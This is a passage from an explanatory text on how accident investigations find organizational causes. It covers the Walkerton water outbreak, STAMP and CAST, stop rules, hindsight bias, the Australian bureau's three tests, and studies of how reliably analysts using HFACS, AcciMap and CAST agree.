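STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the same theory before anything has gone wrong. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards to avoid and draws the control structure. For each control action, the analyst then asks how it could be unsafe in each of the four ways and what could lead a controller to act that way. For the English reactor, an analyst would have asked what would happen if the computer stopped increasing the water too soon. The answer could have led to a new constraint while the plant was still being designed. Engineers have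 since extended STPA to cover deliberate attacks.

### Walkerton, level by level

In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. A judge, Dennis O'Connor, described the events in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002). Leveson, Daouk and colleagues analysed the same accident in *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis*, using an early version of the CAST steps. The hazard was public exposure to contaminated water, so the control structure had to keep the water clean and, if that failed, stop people from drinking it.

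The town drew water from three wells and treated it with chlorine. One of them, Well 5, was shallow and drew from fractured rock, so surface bacteria could reach it quickly. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell and washed manure from a nearby farm into the well. The farmer had followed accepted practice. At least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre should have remained unused after 15 minutes of treatment. This remainder, called the residual, disappears when contamination uses up chlorine faster than the equipment adds it. O'Connor concluded that a continuous monitor with an alarm would have prevented the outbreak, but Well 5 had none.

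Stan Koebel managed the Walkerton waterworks and his brother Frank was the foreman. They were responsible for adding enough chlorine, measuring the residual every day and sending water samples to a laboratory. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* shows that for more than 20 years the staff did these jobs badly and invented records to hide it. They measured the residual only about once a week but filled in the sheets for every day, usually with 0.5 or 0.75. Nine readings that government inspectors took at the wells during the 1990s averaged 0.27. Virtually all the entries for 1999 were false. The staff also filled sample bottles at convenient taps and labelled them with other locations. When the inquiry asked why, Stan Koebel blamed "complacency" and Frank said he "didn't need the aggravation".

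On 13 and 14 May, Frank Koebel checked Well 5 without measuring the chlorine residual and wrote down false figures. A measurement would almost certainly have revealed the contamination. Measuring would probably not have prevented the outbreak, but O'Connor thought daily measurements would very likely have made it much smaller.

The Koebel brothers believed that Walkerton's water was safe without chlorine, and they often drank it untreated. Residents complained about the taste of chlorine, which gave the brothers another reason to use less. Both held operating licences based only on experience and had never taken an examination. Neither knew that *E. coli* was a sign of unsafe water. The Walkerton Inquiry found that a lack of money had not kept them from training. Stan Koebel had counted a marketing course towards his required training hours.

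These beliefs explain much of the carelessness but not the concealment that followed. On 17 May the laboratory told Stan Koebel that samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later, health officials told him that children were ill and asked about the water, and he said he thought it was "okay". He was hiding that he had let Well 7 pump unchlorinated water, and he later had his brother alter that well's records, though the contamination had come through Well 5. If he had told the truth on 19 May, officials would have warned the town that day and probably prevented at least 300 to 400 illnesses.

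Elected commissioners set the utility's policies and were supposed to oversee its manager, Stan Koebel. They focused mainly on its finances and relied on him for everything technical. In 1998 they received an inspection report showing that *E. coli* had repeatedly turned up in treated water. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, they did not ask Koebel for an explanation. They accepted his promise to fix the problems and never checked that he had. They too believed the water was safe, and they did the job much as their predecessors had.

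The local health unit was responsible for deciding whether to tell people to boil their water, and it told them to on 21 May. Its staff first suspected food, because people usually catch this strain of *E. coli* from food and some of the sick lived outside Walkerton. Stan Koebel's assurances misled them further. The laboratory, which had started testing Walkerton's water only that month, could have corrected the health unit's staff, but it had sent its results only to the utility. Leveson and colleagues report that the laboratory's staff considered the results confidential. O'Connor did not fault the health unit for the delay.

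Ontario's Ministry of the Environment approved wells, licensed operators and inspected waterworks. Its staff knew in 1978 that surface water could contaminate Well 5, but they approved the well without formal conditions. From 1994 the ministry's guidelines called for continuous monitors at such wells, but nobody checked which existing wells needed them. By then inspectors did not consult the files that held the old warnings about Well 5, so they treated the well as secure.

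The ministry also had evidence of the false records. In 1979, an inspector measured a chlorine residual of 0.3 where the staff had written 0.5. Later inspectors were not instructed to examine the daily sheets closely, although the same figure day after day should have looked suspicious. They announced their visits about a week ahead. After the 1998 inspection, the ministry again relied on Stan Koebel's promises, and it had not scheduled another inspection by the time of the outbreak. The Walkerton Inquiry concluded that he had learned from this treatment that the rules were not important enough to enforce.

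Ontario's provincial cabinet set the ministry's budget, and Leveson and colleagues say that cuts reduced it by 42 percent. In 1996 the cuts ended government laboratories' testing of town water. Private laboratories took over, but no law required them to report bad results to the ministry and the local health officer. The health minister asked for such a law in 1997. The environment minister declined, saying the existing guideline was enough. Senior officials thought the risks of the cuts were manageable, but there was no evidence that anyone had properly assessed them.

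O'Connor was more certain about some of these decisions than others. He found that with a reporting law, the town would have been warned by 19 May and hundreds of people would not have fallen ill. He said only that the budget cuts in general made the ministry less likely to discover the missing monitors and the bad practices. Both findings identify organizational causes, but only the first comes close to passing a "but for" test. He rejected the government's argument that the utility and its manager were solely responsible.

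### What the analyst has to supply

This kind of analysis takes a lot of work. O'Connor heard 114 witnesses over nine months, and Leveson's team could start from his findings. Leveson argues that the effort is worthwhile because it produces better recommendations, which her team found easy to identify and rank once they had a complete model. Walkerton supports her to some extent, since an investigation that stopped at the Koebels would have done nothing about vulnerable wells in other towns. But a company investigating its own accident can seldom question its regulator, let alone a cabinet, so it will tend to find causes only at the levels it can examine.

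The results also depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. Leveson criticizes investigators for choosing subjectively which events to put in a chain, but an analyst using STAMP has to choose which controllers to include and decide what each should have done. In their analysis of the Walkerton outbreak, Leveson and colleagues included the growth of factory farming and Ontario's lack of controls on farmland near wells. The Walkerton Inquiry considered the province's agricultural programmes, groundwater strategy and land use planning, and concluded that they did not cause the outbreak.

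Leveson replies that STAMP helps to separate facts from interpretations, and that her team's models were more complete than the official reports. Completeness is a doubtful advantage if some of the additional factors made no difference. Still, the two analyses had different purposes. A province may have good reason to protect its wells from farm waste even if that would not have prevented this outbreak. An analyst should say which findings explain the accident and which are other weaknesses the analysis also found.

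Like the Swiss cheese model, STAMP fits any accident, because by its definition every accident involves an unenforced constraint. Leveson hypothesizes only that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, which researchers can examine by comparing STAMP with other methods.

STAMP is weaker on power and interests. Leveson's general diagram includes lobbying in the feedback legislators receive about how well their controls are working. Lobbyists do provide information, but they also try to get rid of controls that cost their clients money. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry showed this kind of influence more directly, with shipowners influencing both the legislators and the societies that certify their ships.

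The same difficulty arises with Ontario's cabinet. Leveson and colleagues, who relied on the inquiry and on a magazine article by a local farmer, label repeated warnings about drinking water "ignored feedback". They also report that in 1997 officials warned of lawsuits if the weakened ministry failed to prevent an environmental accident. The government responded with a law protecting itself from such suits. Missing information cannot explain why ministers acted on the legal danger but not on the danger to the water.

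Leveson could answer that an analyst using STAMP must examine the goals and motives of every human controller, so the method includes interests. But the analyst has to discover them by other means. Leveson (2020) also argues in *Safety III* that the most effective safety measures raise productivity instead of competing with it. That may be true of a company that would pay for its own accidents. At Walkerton, the province saved the money and the town's residents bore the harm, so better feedback alone might not have changed the decision.

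## Deciding where the search for causes stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an analyst has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point determines which organizations appear in the findings. Leveson's team and O'Connor stopped in different places when they studied the Walkerton outbreak, and both could have traced the causes further back. The cabinet that cut the environment ministry's budget, for example, had won an election on a promise to cut spending, and voters had reasons for electing it.

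Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, called the rule that ends the search for causes a stop rule. He described it as pragmatic because it depends on what the analyst needs, and nothing in the accident itself determines where to stop. He also thought it had ethical and legal implications. Many analysts follow a stop rule without stating it.

### Familiar, fixable or out of evidence

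According to Rasmussen, a search for causes tends to end when the analyst finds something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, finds something with a known cure, or runs out of evidence.

The first rule usually favours managers and designers. Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* that people tend to stop searching for causes when they reach whoever was closest to the failure and could have acted differently. In their oldest example, from 1796, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because the assistant's observations did not match his own. Maskelyne stopped at a familiar explanation, a careless assistant, before considering the observation method. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later found that observers differed widely because the method required them to combine what they saw through a telescope with what they heard from a clock.

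However, the causes that investigators find familiar can change. Since *Challenger* and *Columbia*, investigators have become familiar with schedule pressure and poor safety culture, and they can stop at either as lazily as their predecessors stopped at pilot error.

Under the second rule, where the search stops depends on who is looking for a cure. By 1947, investigations of American military crashes had blamed pilot error. The psychologists Fitts and Jones then studied cockpits and found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of how designers had arranged them. A training officer looking for something he can fix will stop at the pilot, while a cockpit designer will stop at the layout. At Walkerton, the utility's commissioners could have replaced their manager, the ministry could have made its inspections unannounced, and the cabinet could have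 required laboratories to report bad results. Each could have stopped at a real cause it could fix without looking any higher.

The third rule, stopping when the evidence runs out, has a weakness even though it seems the most respectable. Accidents leave more evidence about some of the people involved than others. A cockpit recorder preserves what the pilots said in their last minutes, but nothing records the meeting at which executives might have discussed maintenance and didn't. An investigator without the legal power to question officials will also run out of evidence sooner.

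The investigator's method also affects where the search ends. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all were based on the same general model, in which unsafe acts combine with latent conditions in a linear sequence. They argued that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model, and that those causes then become the things to fix. Because they studied manuals, their evidence shows what organizations tell investigators to look for, and some investigators surely ignore the manual. Still, it is easy to believe that a checklist such as HFACS limits the search, because it has no category for a regulator.

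### Has the pendulum swung too far?

Reason had done as much as anyone to make investigators look for causes higher in the organization, and he was among the first to worry that they had gone too far. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards contributions far from the accident in time and place. They also quote a 2004 warning by Young and colleagues that investigators using Reason's model could turn an investigation into "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main factor was an ordinary human error.

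In 1999 Reason returned to the subject and asked how much each kind of factor, from the individual to the whole society, helps analysts understand, predict and prevent accidents. He had three objections to the remote factors. They have little causal specificity, meaning that they could lead to almost any accident, so they don't explain why a particular one happened. The people who have to act on the findings cannot control them. They are also present in organizations that have no accident.

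The first objection works better against vague factors than against remote ones. It holds for a phrase such as "commercial pressure", which an investigator could write after any accident at any company. But a remote factor can still be specific. O'Connor could tie Ontario's lack of a law on reporting test results to a particular delayed warning.

Whether a factor is outside someone's control depends on who receives the report. A plant manager cannot change the regulator's budget, so a plant's internal investigation may reasonably leave it out. A public inquiry has less reason to leave it out, because it reports to the government that sets that budget.

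Reason's third objection is the most serious because it is about evidence. If thin staffing is just as common at companies that have never had an accident, there seem to be no grounds for blaming it for this one. But thin staffing can still matter, as some invented figures show. Suppose 10,000 plants operate for a year and 9,000 of them are thinly staffed. Two in every thousand of the thinly staffed plants have a serious accident, compared with one in every two thousand of the others. On average, the thinly staffed plants then have 18 accidents and the others have half an accident.

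Of the thinly staffed plants, 99.8 percent get through the year without an accident. An investigator who reviewed the accidents would find thin staffing in about 97 percent of them, but could dismiss it because 90 percent of all plants are thinly staffed, so it hardly distinguishes the plants with accidents from the rest. Thin staffing is still the best thing to change, because the expected number of accidents would fall from 18.5 to 5 if every plant hired enough people.

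The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same argument about disease in 1985. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would suggest that lung cancer was genetic, because there would be no non-smokers.

This answers Reason only in principle, because the calculation needs an accident rate for plants without the condition, and a single accident cannot provide one. If nobody has compared accident rates, an investigator can say that thin staffing may have raised the risk and that hiring more people looks sensible, but not that thin staffing caused the accident. Reason was right that many reports go further.

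### Knowing how it ended

The investigator also knows the outcome, which the people under investigation did not. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British won gave it about 57 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they too gave a higher probability to the outcome they had heard.

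Once people know an outcome, they overestimate what others knew beforehand and even misremember what they knew themselves. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. According to Woods and Cook, it persists even when experimenters warn people about it and tell them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

A related effect, outcome bias, leads people to judge the quality of a decision by its outcome. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Much like accident investigators, these reviewers were experts judging their own field.

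Safety researchers usually cite such results to defend operators, but the same results can be used just as well to defend managers. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some enlightened people explain that the real failures were the managers' and designers'. The enlightened people have no good reply when the managers protest that they did not know what would happen, that they had budgets and deadlines, and that their critics have the benefit of hindsight.

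An investigator who excuses the pilot because the danger was not obvious at the time has to apply the same test to the finance director. After an accident, earlier budget cuts seem reckless, including those a careful manager would have made. Woods and Cook recommend reconstructing what people knew, what they were attending to and which goals they were balancing, and CAST requires much the same for every controller. This reduces hindsight bias but can't remove it, because the investigator still chose which decisions to reconstruct by working backwards from the accident. Documents written before the accident protect better against this bias. The engineers' unanswered questions about the Davis-Besse memo count against Babcock & Wilcox because the engineers raised them before Three Mile Island.

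### Three tests in Australia

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, a government body that investigates air, sea and rail accidents without assigning blame, has put its own procedure in writing. Walker and Bills, two of its officials, explain it in the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Investigators use a version of Reason's model to think of possible factors, starting with the events themselves and moving out through individual actions, local conditions and risk controls to organizational influences. They then put each possible factor through three tests:

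1. Existence: did the event happen, or was the condition present?
2. Influence: without it, would the accident probably not have happened, or have been less serious, or would another contributing factor probably have been absent?
3. Importance: even if the investigators cannot show that it had an influence, does the transport industry need to know about it?

The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probably" as a likelihood of 66 percent or more, a figure taken from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A factor that passes the first two tests is a contributing factor. One that exists and matters but fails the test of influence is called an "other factor that increased risk". Investigators use this label both when a factor probably made no difference and when they cannot tell whether it did.

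In the *Herald of Free Enterprise* case, the tests can be applied to the pressure that managers ashore put on crews to leave Zeebrugge early. The pressure easily passes the test of existence, since Sheen established that it occurred. For the test of influence, an investigator has to judge whether the chief officer would have stayed by the doors until they closed if nobody had been hurrying him. Perhaps he would have, but company orders also required him to be on the bridge at about that time. An investigator who puts the probability of his staying at 70 percent will call the pressure a contributing factor, while one who puts it at 60 percent will not.

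The colleague then considers importance. The same managers could hurry the crew of the next ship, so the pressure is worth reporting whether or not it affected the crew that evening. It is also what the bureau calls a safety issue, a continuing weakness in an organization or system rather than one person's lapse. Either way, the company reads about the pressure in the findings. The great merit of this procedure is that two investigators can disagree about a probability that nobody can measure and still both include the managers.

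The test of influence is more lenient towards remote factors than it first appears, because it relates each factor only to the next link in the chain. The investigator had to judge whether the managers' pressure influenced the chief officer's departure from the car deck, not whether it influenced the capsize. The bureau calls this a link-by-link approach. Courts generally ask how a factor relates to the accident itself. Suppose a management decision is three links from an accident and each link just reaches a probability of 66 percent. If the links are independent and the decision had no other effect, the probability that a different decision would have prevented the accident is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29 percent, whereas an Australian civil court requires more than 50 percent.

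The ATSB acknowledges that factors are usually less closely related to the accident as investigators move outwards. It argues that the approach uncovers more problems worth fixing and keeps safety findings distinct from legal ones. That is reasonable for a body whose job is prevention, but not every "contributing factor" in its reports is one whose absence would probably have prevented the accident.

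Organizations criticized in such findings may well object. The first major investigation to use the framework was into the crash of a Metro 23 airliner near Lockhart River, Queensland, in May 2005, which killed all 15 people aboard. The bureau's findings included weaknesses in how Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had overseen the airline. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the authority criticized both the bureau's model and its standard of proof. The head of a government review and a state coroner each examined the complaints and concluded that most were unwarranted.

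Australian courts expect stronger evidence for more serious findings, a principle known as the Briginshaw scale. The bureau applies this safeguard only to some extent, and how far it should do so remains in dispute. A regulator or company that the public will hold responsible for 15 deaths has some reason to want the bureau to apply it more fully, even if the report disclaims blame.

### One probable cause or a list

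US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to determine the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. The board usually names a probable cause first, then the contributing factors. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists causes and contributing factors together, followed by a separate list of risks. Ranking causes gives readers a short answer, but it can also encourage investigators to put the crew's last action first and the company's practices second.

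*On the Over-Emphasis of Human 'Error' as a Cause of Aviation Accidents* (Johnson and Holloway, 2004) counted the causes given in American and Canadian reports on major aviation accidents from 1996 to 2003. The reports attributed most of the accidents to human error. Many also mentioned managers or regulators, but more often as contributory causes than as primary ones. This could mean that investigators still give organizations too little weight, or that organizational problems really did make less difference. Johnson and Holloway could not tell which, because they were counting what investigators had written and could not check it against the accidents.

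Investigators using the American format can look for causes beyond the crew. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, near Washington, killing 67 people. An old-fashioned investigation could have blamed the helicopter crew, who were flying above the 200-foot limit for their route and had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it.

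The National Transportation Safety Board's January 2026 statement of probable cause began with the Federal Aviation Administration, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on earlier recommendations. The board also faulted the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. It then listed the helicopter crew's failure to do so, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The board included all of these in the probable cause, before it listed the contributing factors.

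This accident also tests Reason's third objection. In March 2025 the board reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. None of those encounters ended in a collision, so the route's closeness to the jets did not usually lead to an accident. But a helicopter at the top of its permitted height could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet approaching one of the runways, leaving very little room for an altimeter error or a pilot looking at the wrong aircraft. The figures also weaken the objection that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because the records of those encounters existed before the collision.

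The board still had to stop somewhere. The contributing factors it listed included an unsustainable rate of arrivals at the airport and the airlines' scheduling practices. Its statement did not name Congress, which had authorized extra flights there several times since 2000. A historian of the accident might well trace the causes back to Congress. The Federal Aviation Administration, however, could close the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route on its own, and did within two months of the collision.

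## How well the methods work

Lundberg and his colleagues argued that investigators find what they look for, which depends on their method. If so, investigators using different methods should find different causes in the same accident. Researchers have tested this, and also whether two people using the same method reach the same findings. It has been much harder to establish whether acting on those findings prevents accidents.

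### One accident, several methods

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg, in the north of England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the movable rails in position had worked loose and broken. An inspection due five days earlier should have caught this. With staff short and little time allowed on the track, the local manager had combined the inspection with one of his own. He forgot to check the points, but the maintenance records showed the inspection as done.

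In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) analysed the derailment with three methods: the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version of Reason's model, Rasmussen's AcciMap, and Leveson's CAST. All three led them to the missed inspection and to how Network Rail, the company that ran the track, managed maintenance. The methods differed mostly in what else they showed.

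| Method | What it showed best | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Australian bureau's model | The many weak safeguards and local conditions behind a few individual errors | How missing feedback affected managers' decisions |
| AcciMap | How decisions at each level of the company affected the work on the track | The same feedback, and any role for the national government |
| CAST | Who was responsible for what, and what information each of them lacked | Whether Network Rail's reorganizations since 2002 had raised the risk |

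No method could have filled two of these gaps, because the official report contained nothing about the government's role and too little about the reorganizations. CAST took about twice as long as the other two methods because it has more steps and needs more information about the organization. Its results were also spread over several documents, while each of the other methods showed the accident on one chart. Underwood and Waterson concluded that Reason's model is still a workable way to analyse a whole system, and that the newer methods evolved from it.

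Their design made agreement likely, however. Both researchers worked from the same official report, one of them carried out two of the three analyses, and they discussed their differences until they agreed. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) instead had separate analysts independently apply AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The results differed significantly, but since each method had its own analyst, some of the difference may have come from the analysts rather than the methods.

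Researchers need several analyses with each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four existing analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, some using AcciMap and some STAMP. The overlap in causes between analysts using the same method was 65 percent for STAMP and 38 percent for AcciMap. The overlap between methods was as low as 8 percent. This suggests that the choice of method matters, although four analyses are very few, and someone had to judge when two differently worded causes were the same.

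Ratings of the methods are weaker evidence. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to a 2018 collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They judged that only AcciMap and CAST cover every level from the equipment up to the government, and recommended AcciMap overall. But they did the rating themselves, and two of their four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap.

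### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of whether analysts agree is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same answer. It can be flattering, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts sort 100 causes into front-line and organizational ones, and each calls 80 front-line and 20 organizational. They agree on 70 front-line causes and 10 organizational ones, so their agreement is 80 percent. If each had sorted the causes at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on average on 68 percent of the causes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

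The low figure reflects real disagreement, since the second analyst agreed on only 10 of the 20 causes that the first called organizational. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" and one above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these cut-offs are only conventions.

### Sorting causes with HFACS

HFACS is the easiest method to test because it gives analysts a fixed list of categories. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people who had just finished a two-day course to sort 95 causes from real accident reports, using a version of HFACS with 19 categories. On average, two people agreed on which of the four levels a cause belonged to 85 percent of the time, and on its category 69 percent of the time. The kappas, adapted for many raters, were 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories.

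| HFACS level | Kappa for the level | Lowest and highest kappa among its categories |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational influences | 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.82 |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.76 |

People agreed almost as well on organizational causes as on front-line errors. "Organizational climate", which looks like one of the vaguest categories on the list, had a kappa of 0.80. The lowest kappa, 0.46, was for "decision error", a front-line category that people often confused with "skill-based error". People had the most trouble with the supervision level. For one statement, no category received more than 22 percent of the answers, and the most common choices were a violation by a supervisor and a violation by a front-line worker.

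Ergai's participants had an easier task than an investigator does, because someone else had already found the causes and written each one down. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) asked people to find the causes in incident reports themselves, using a version of HFACS adapted for the Australian Defence Force. According to Ergai, these participants agreed with one another only 39.9 percent of the time. When four of them coded reports again 4 to 11 months later, they matched their earlier answers a little over 40 percent of the time.

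Working from full reports may explain part of the difference between these studies. Ergai cites earlier research in which it lowered agreement by about 10 percent, which isn't enough to explain the whole gap. Training probably matters too. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists who had taught themselves the original HFACS from a workbook. By Ergai's account, each group agreed on the category only about 35 percent of the time. A 2015 review, *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, also found higher agreement where people had more training and where organizations had changed the framework less.

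More detailed lists seem to reduce agreement further. The US Department of Defense added 147 specific codes to HFACS. *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010) reports that trained raters agreed that a code was causal for an average of only 22.5 percent of the codes they selected. If a safety office counts such codes over the years, the trends it finds may therefore come from changes in its staff.

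### Drawing the arrows

AcciMap and CAST require an analyst to show how causes are connected as well as sort them. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained 30 safety practitioners in both methods, using the *Herald of Free Enterprise* for practice. The participants then analysed the Uber collision twice, four weeks apart. The researchers supplied the lists of causes so that the study would test the methods rather than the participants' ability to read a report.

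The researchers mainly used a hit rate, the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in another, and they wanted at least 80 percent. Among ten experienced participants, typical hit rates were 57 percent for CAST and 42 percent for AcciMap. The comparison favored CAST somewhat, because participants received a finished control structure, which an investigator normally has to draw first, and had only 17 causes to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap.

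AcciMap's results were least consistent for the arrows between causes. Participants who placed a cause at one level of the system usually put it there again a month later, with an average hit rate of 76 percent, but the average for arrows was only 36 percent. Between different people, the typical figure for arrows was 27 percent. This is a serious weakness for an analyst who wants to show that an organization contributed to an accident, because only the arrows connect a boardroom decision to what happened on the road.

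A study of AcciMap in healthcare supports the same conclusion. Hulme and colleagues report that Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams analyse the same case. The teams identified causes close to the patient more consistently than organizational ones, and drew 15, 21 and 31 links between causes. This is compatible with Ergai's result, because people can agree that a sentence about a company's budget describes an organizational cause and still disagree about whether the budget belongs in the analysis or what it affected.

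These studies tested CAST, and their results may not apply to STPA, because analysts using STPA have to imagine future unsafe actions instead of explaining past ones.

Agreement among analysts also doesn't show that they are accurate, since they can all make the same mistake. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, an earlier study by the same team (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues), compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts and found weak to moderate correlations for both AcciMap and CAST. This comparison still tests analyses only against other people's judgement, because nobody has a definitive analysis of a real accident.

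### Why investigators keep the simpler models

The newer methods remain more popular with researchers than with professional accident investigators. Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, interviewed 42 safety professionals to find out why and concluded that there are several reasons, some related to awareness of the methods and others to adopting and using them.

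Underwood and Waterson describe several practical considerations that affect the choice of method. An investigator may be under commercial and legal pressure to explain an accident quickly. A consultant who has to establish credibility with a client may not want to try an unfamiliar method on a live case. Companies often want to count causes across many accidents, which is easier with a standard list of categories. People also choose methods that suit the way they already think, and the Swiss cheese model's image of holes in slices is easy to remember.

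Underwood then had six trainee investigators take part in a simulated investigation and analyse their evidence with STAMP, the newer approach. It did not meet their needs for ease of use or a clear picture of the results. Six trainees can't represent a profession, but their complaint about the picture fits what happened with Grayrigg. Investigators have to explain their findings to executives and bereaved families, and that is harder with several documents about control structures.

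This reluctance would matter more if the newer methods reliably found important causes that the older ones missed. Judging by the Grayrigg evidence, they often may not, at least when the person using the older model already knows to look at the whole organization. For a small company investigating a minor accident, twice the time is a lot to spend on a more complete account of who lacked which information.

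### Do the remedies prevent accidents?

An investigation can give a convincing account of organizational causes without showing whether the remedies work. Many companies adopt a safety management system, a formal set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits. Robson and colleagues (2007), in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, searched eight databases and found 13 studies good enough to review. The results were generally favourable, but only one study was of high quality, and the reviewers judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. A company that adopts one voluntarily may already have managers who care more about safety, or more money to spend on it, and either could reduce injuries without the system.

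Other researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure safety climate, meaning employees' shared impression of how much their organization values safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined many such studies and confirmed that workplaces with a better climate have fewer injuries. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor. But injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries, so part of the association probably arises because people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their managers. Some questionnaires also asked about things too close to injuries, which inflated the results. When employees report both the climate and their own injuries, their general mood or resentment of the company can affect both answers.

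An experiment avoids most of these problems. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26 percent. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction in injuries could plausibly have been as small as 2 percent or as large as 18 percent. Still, because the regulator chose employers at random, this is good evidence that a regulator's decisions affect how many workers get hurt.

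Disasters are too rare to study in this way, so this evidence does not cover them. Suppose a company has 100 plants, each with a one in a thousand chance of a major accident every year, and introduces reforms that halve the risk. The probability of having no major accident in the next ten years is about 61 percent with the reforms, and would have been about 37 percent without them. Ten years without a major accident would therefore be only slight evidence that the reforms had worked.

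Researchers and companies therefore often count minor injuries instead, which can mislead them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries. Preventing falls takes different work from preventing explosions, so a company can get better at one while neglecting the other. Wolf counted chemical releases at refineries, which are more closely related to fires and explosions than minor injuries are, but his study could not show what would happen if an owner raised the budget.

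Comparisons between whole industries are no more conclusive. Stanton and colleagues point out that British aviation, shipping and railways each had a permanent investigation branch when they wrote, while roads had none. About 1,700 people a year died on the roads, compared with nine in accidents at sea in 2017. But far more people travel by road, most of them are not professionals, and nobody controls who shares the road with them. An investigation branch might well save lives, but we can't tell how many from the difference in deaths.

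Recommendations also can't prevent accidents unless somebody carries them out, and the earlier ones at King's Cross were not carried out. It is easy to check whether a company has installed a new valve, but harder to check its claim to have "strengthened its safety culture", which it can make after doing little more than holding a training course. If accidents continue, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the recommendation was wrong or the company never followed it. Counting the recommendations that organizations formally accept doesn't settle this either.

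The numbers are much better evidence that organizations affect safety in general than that a particular decision did. An investigator can't determine the effect of one cancelled inspection from an average reduction of 9.4 percent across hundreds of workplaces. That requires evidence from the case itself, which varies in strength. At Walkerton, O'Connor had much stronger evidence about the missing reporting law than about the budget cuts, and he could not have learned how much difference the cuts made from studies of other organizations.

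## Telling mistake from misconduct

Looking for organizational causes means explaining why people acted as they did, which can easily sound like excusing them. Short staffing may help explain why one inspector forgot a check and why another certified a check that never happened, but few people would judge the two inspectors alike. Safety researchers therefore needed a way to count short staffing as a cause in both cases without treating the false certificate as an honest error.

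### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

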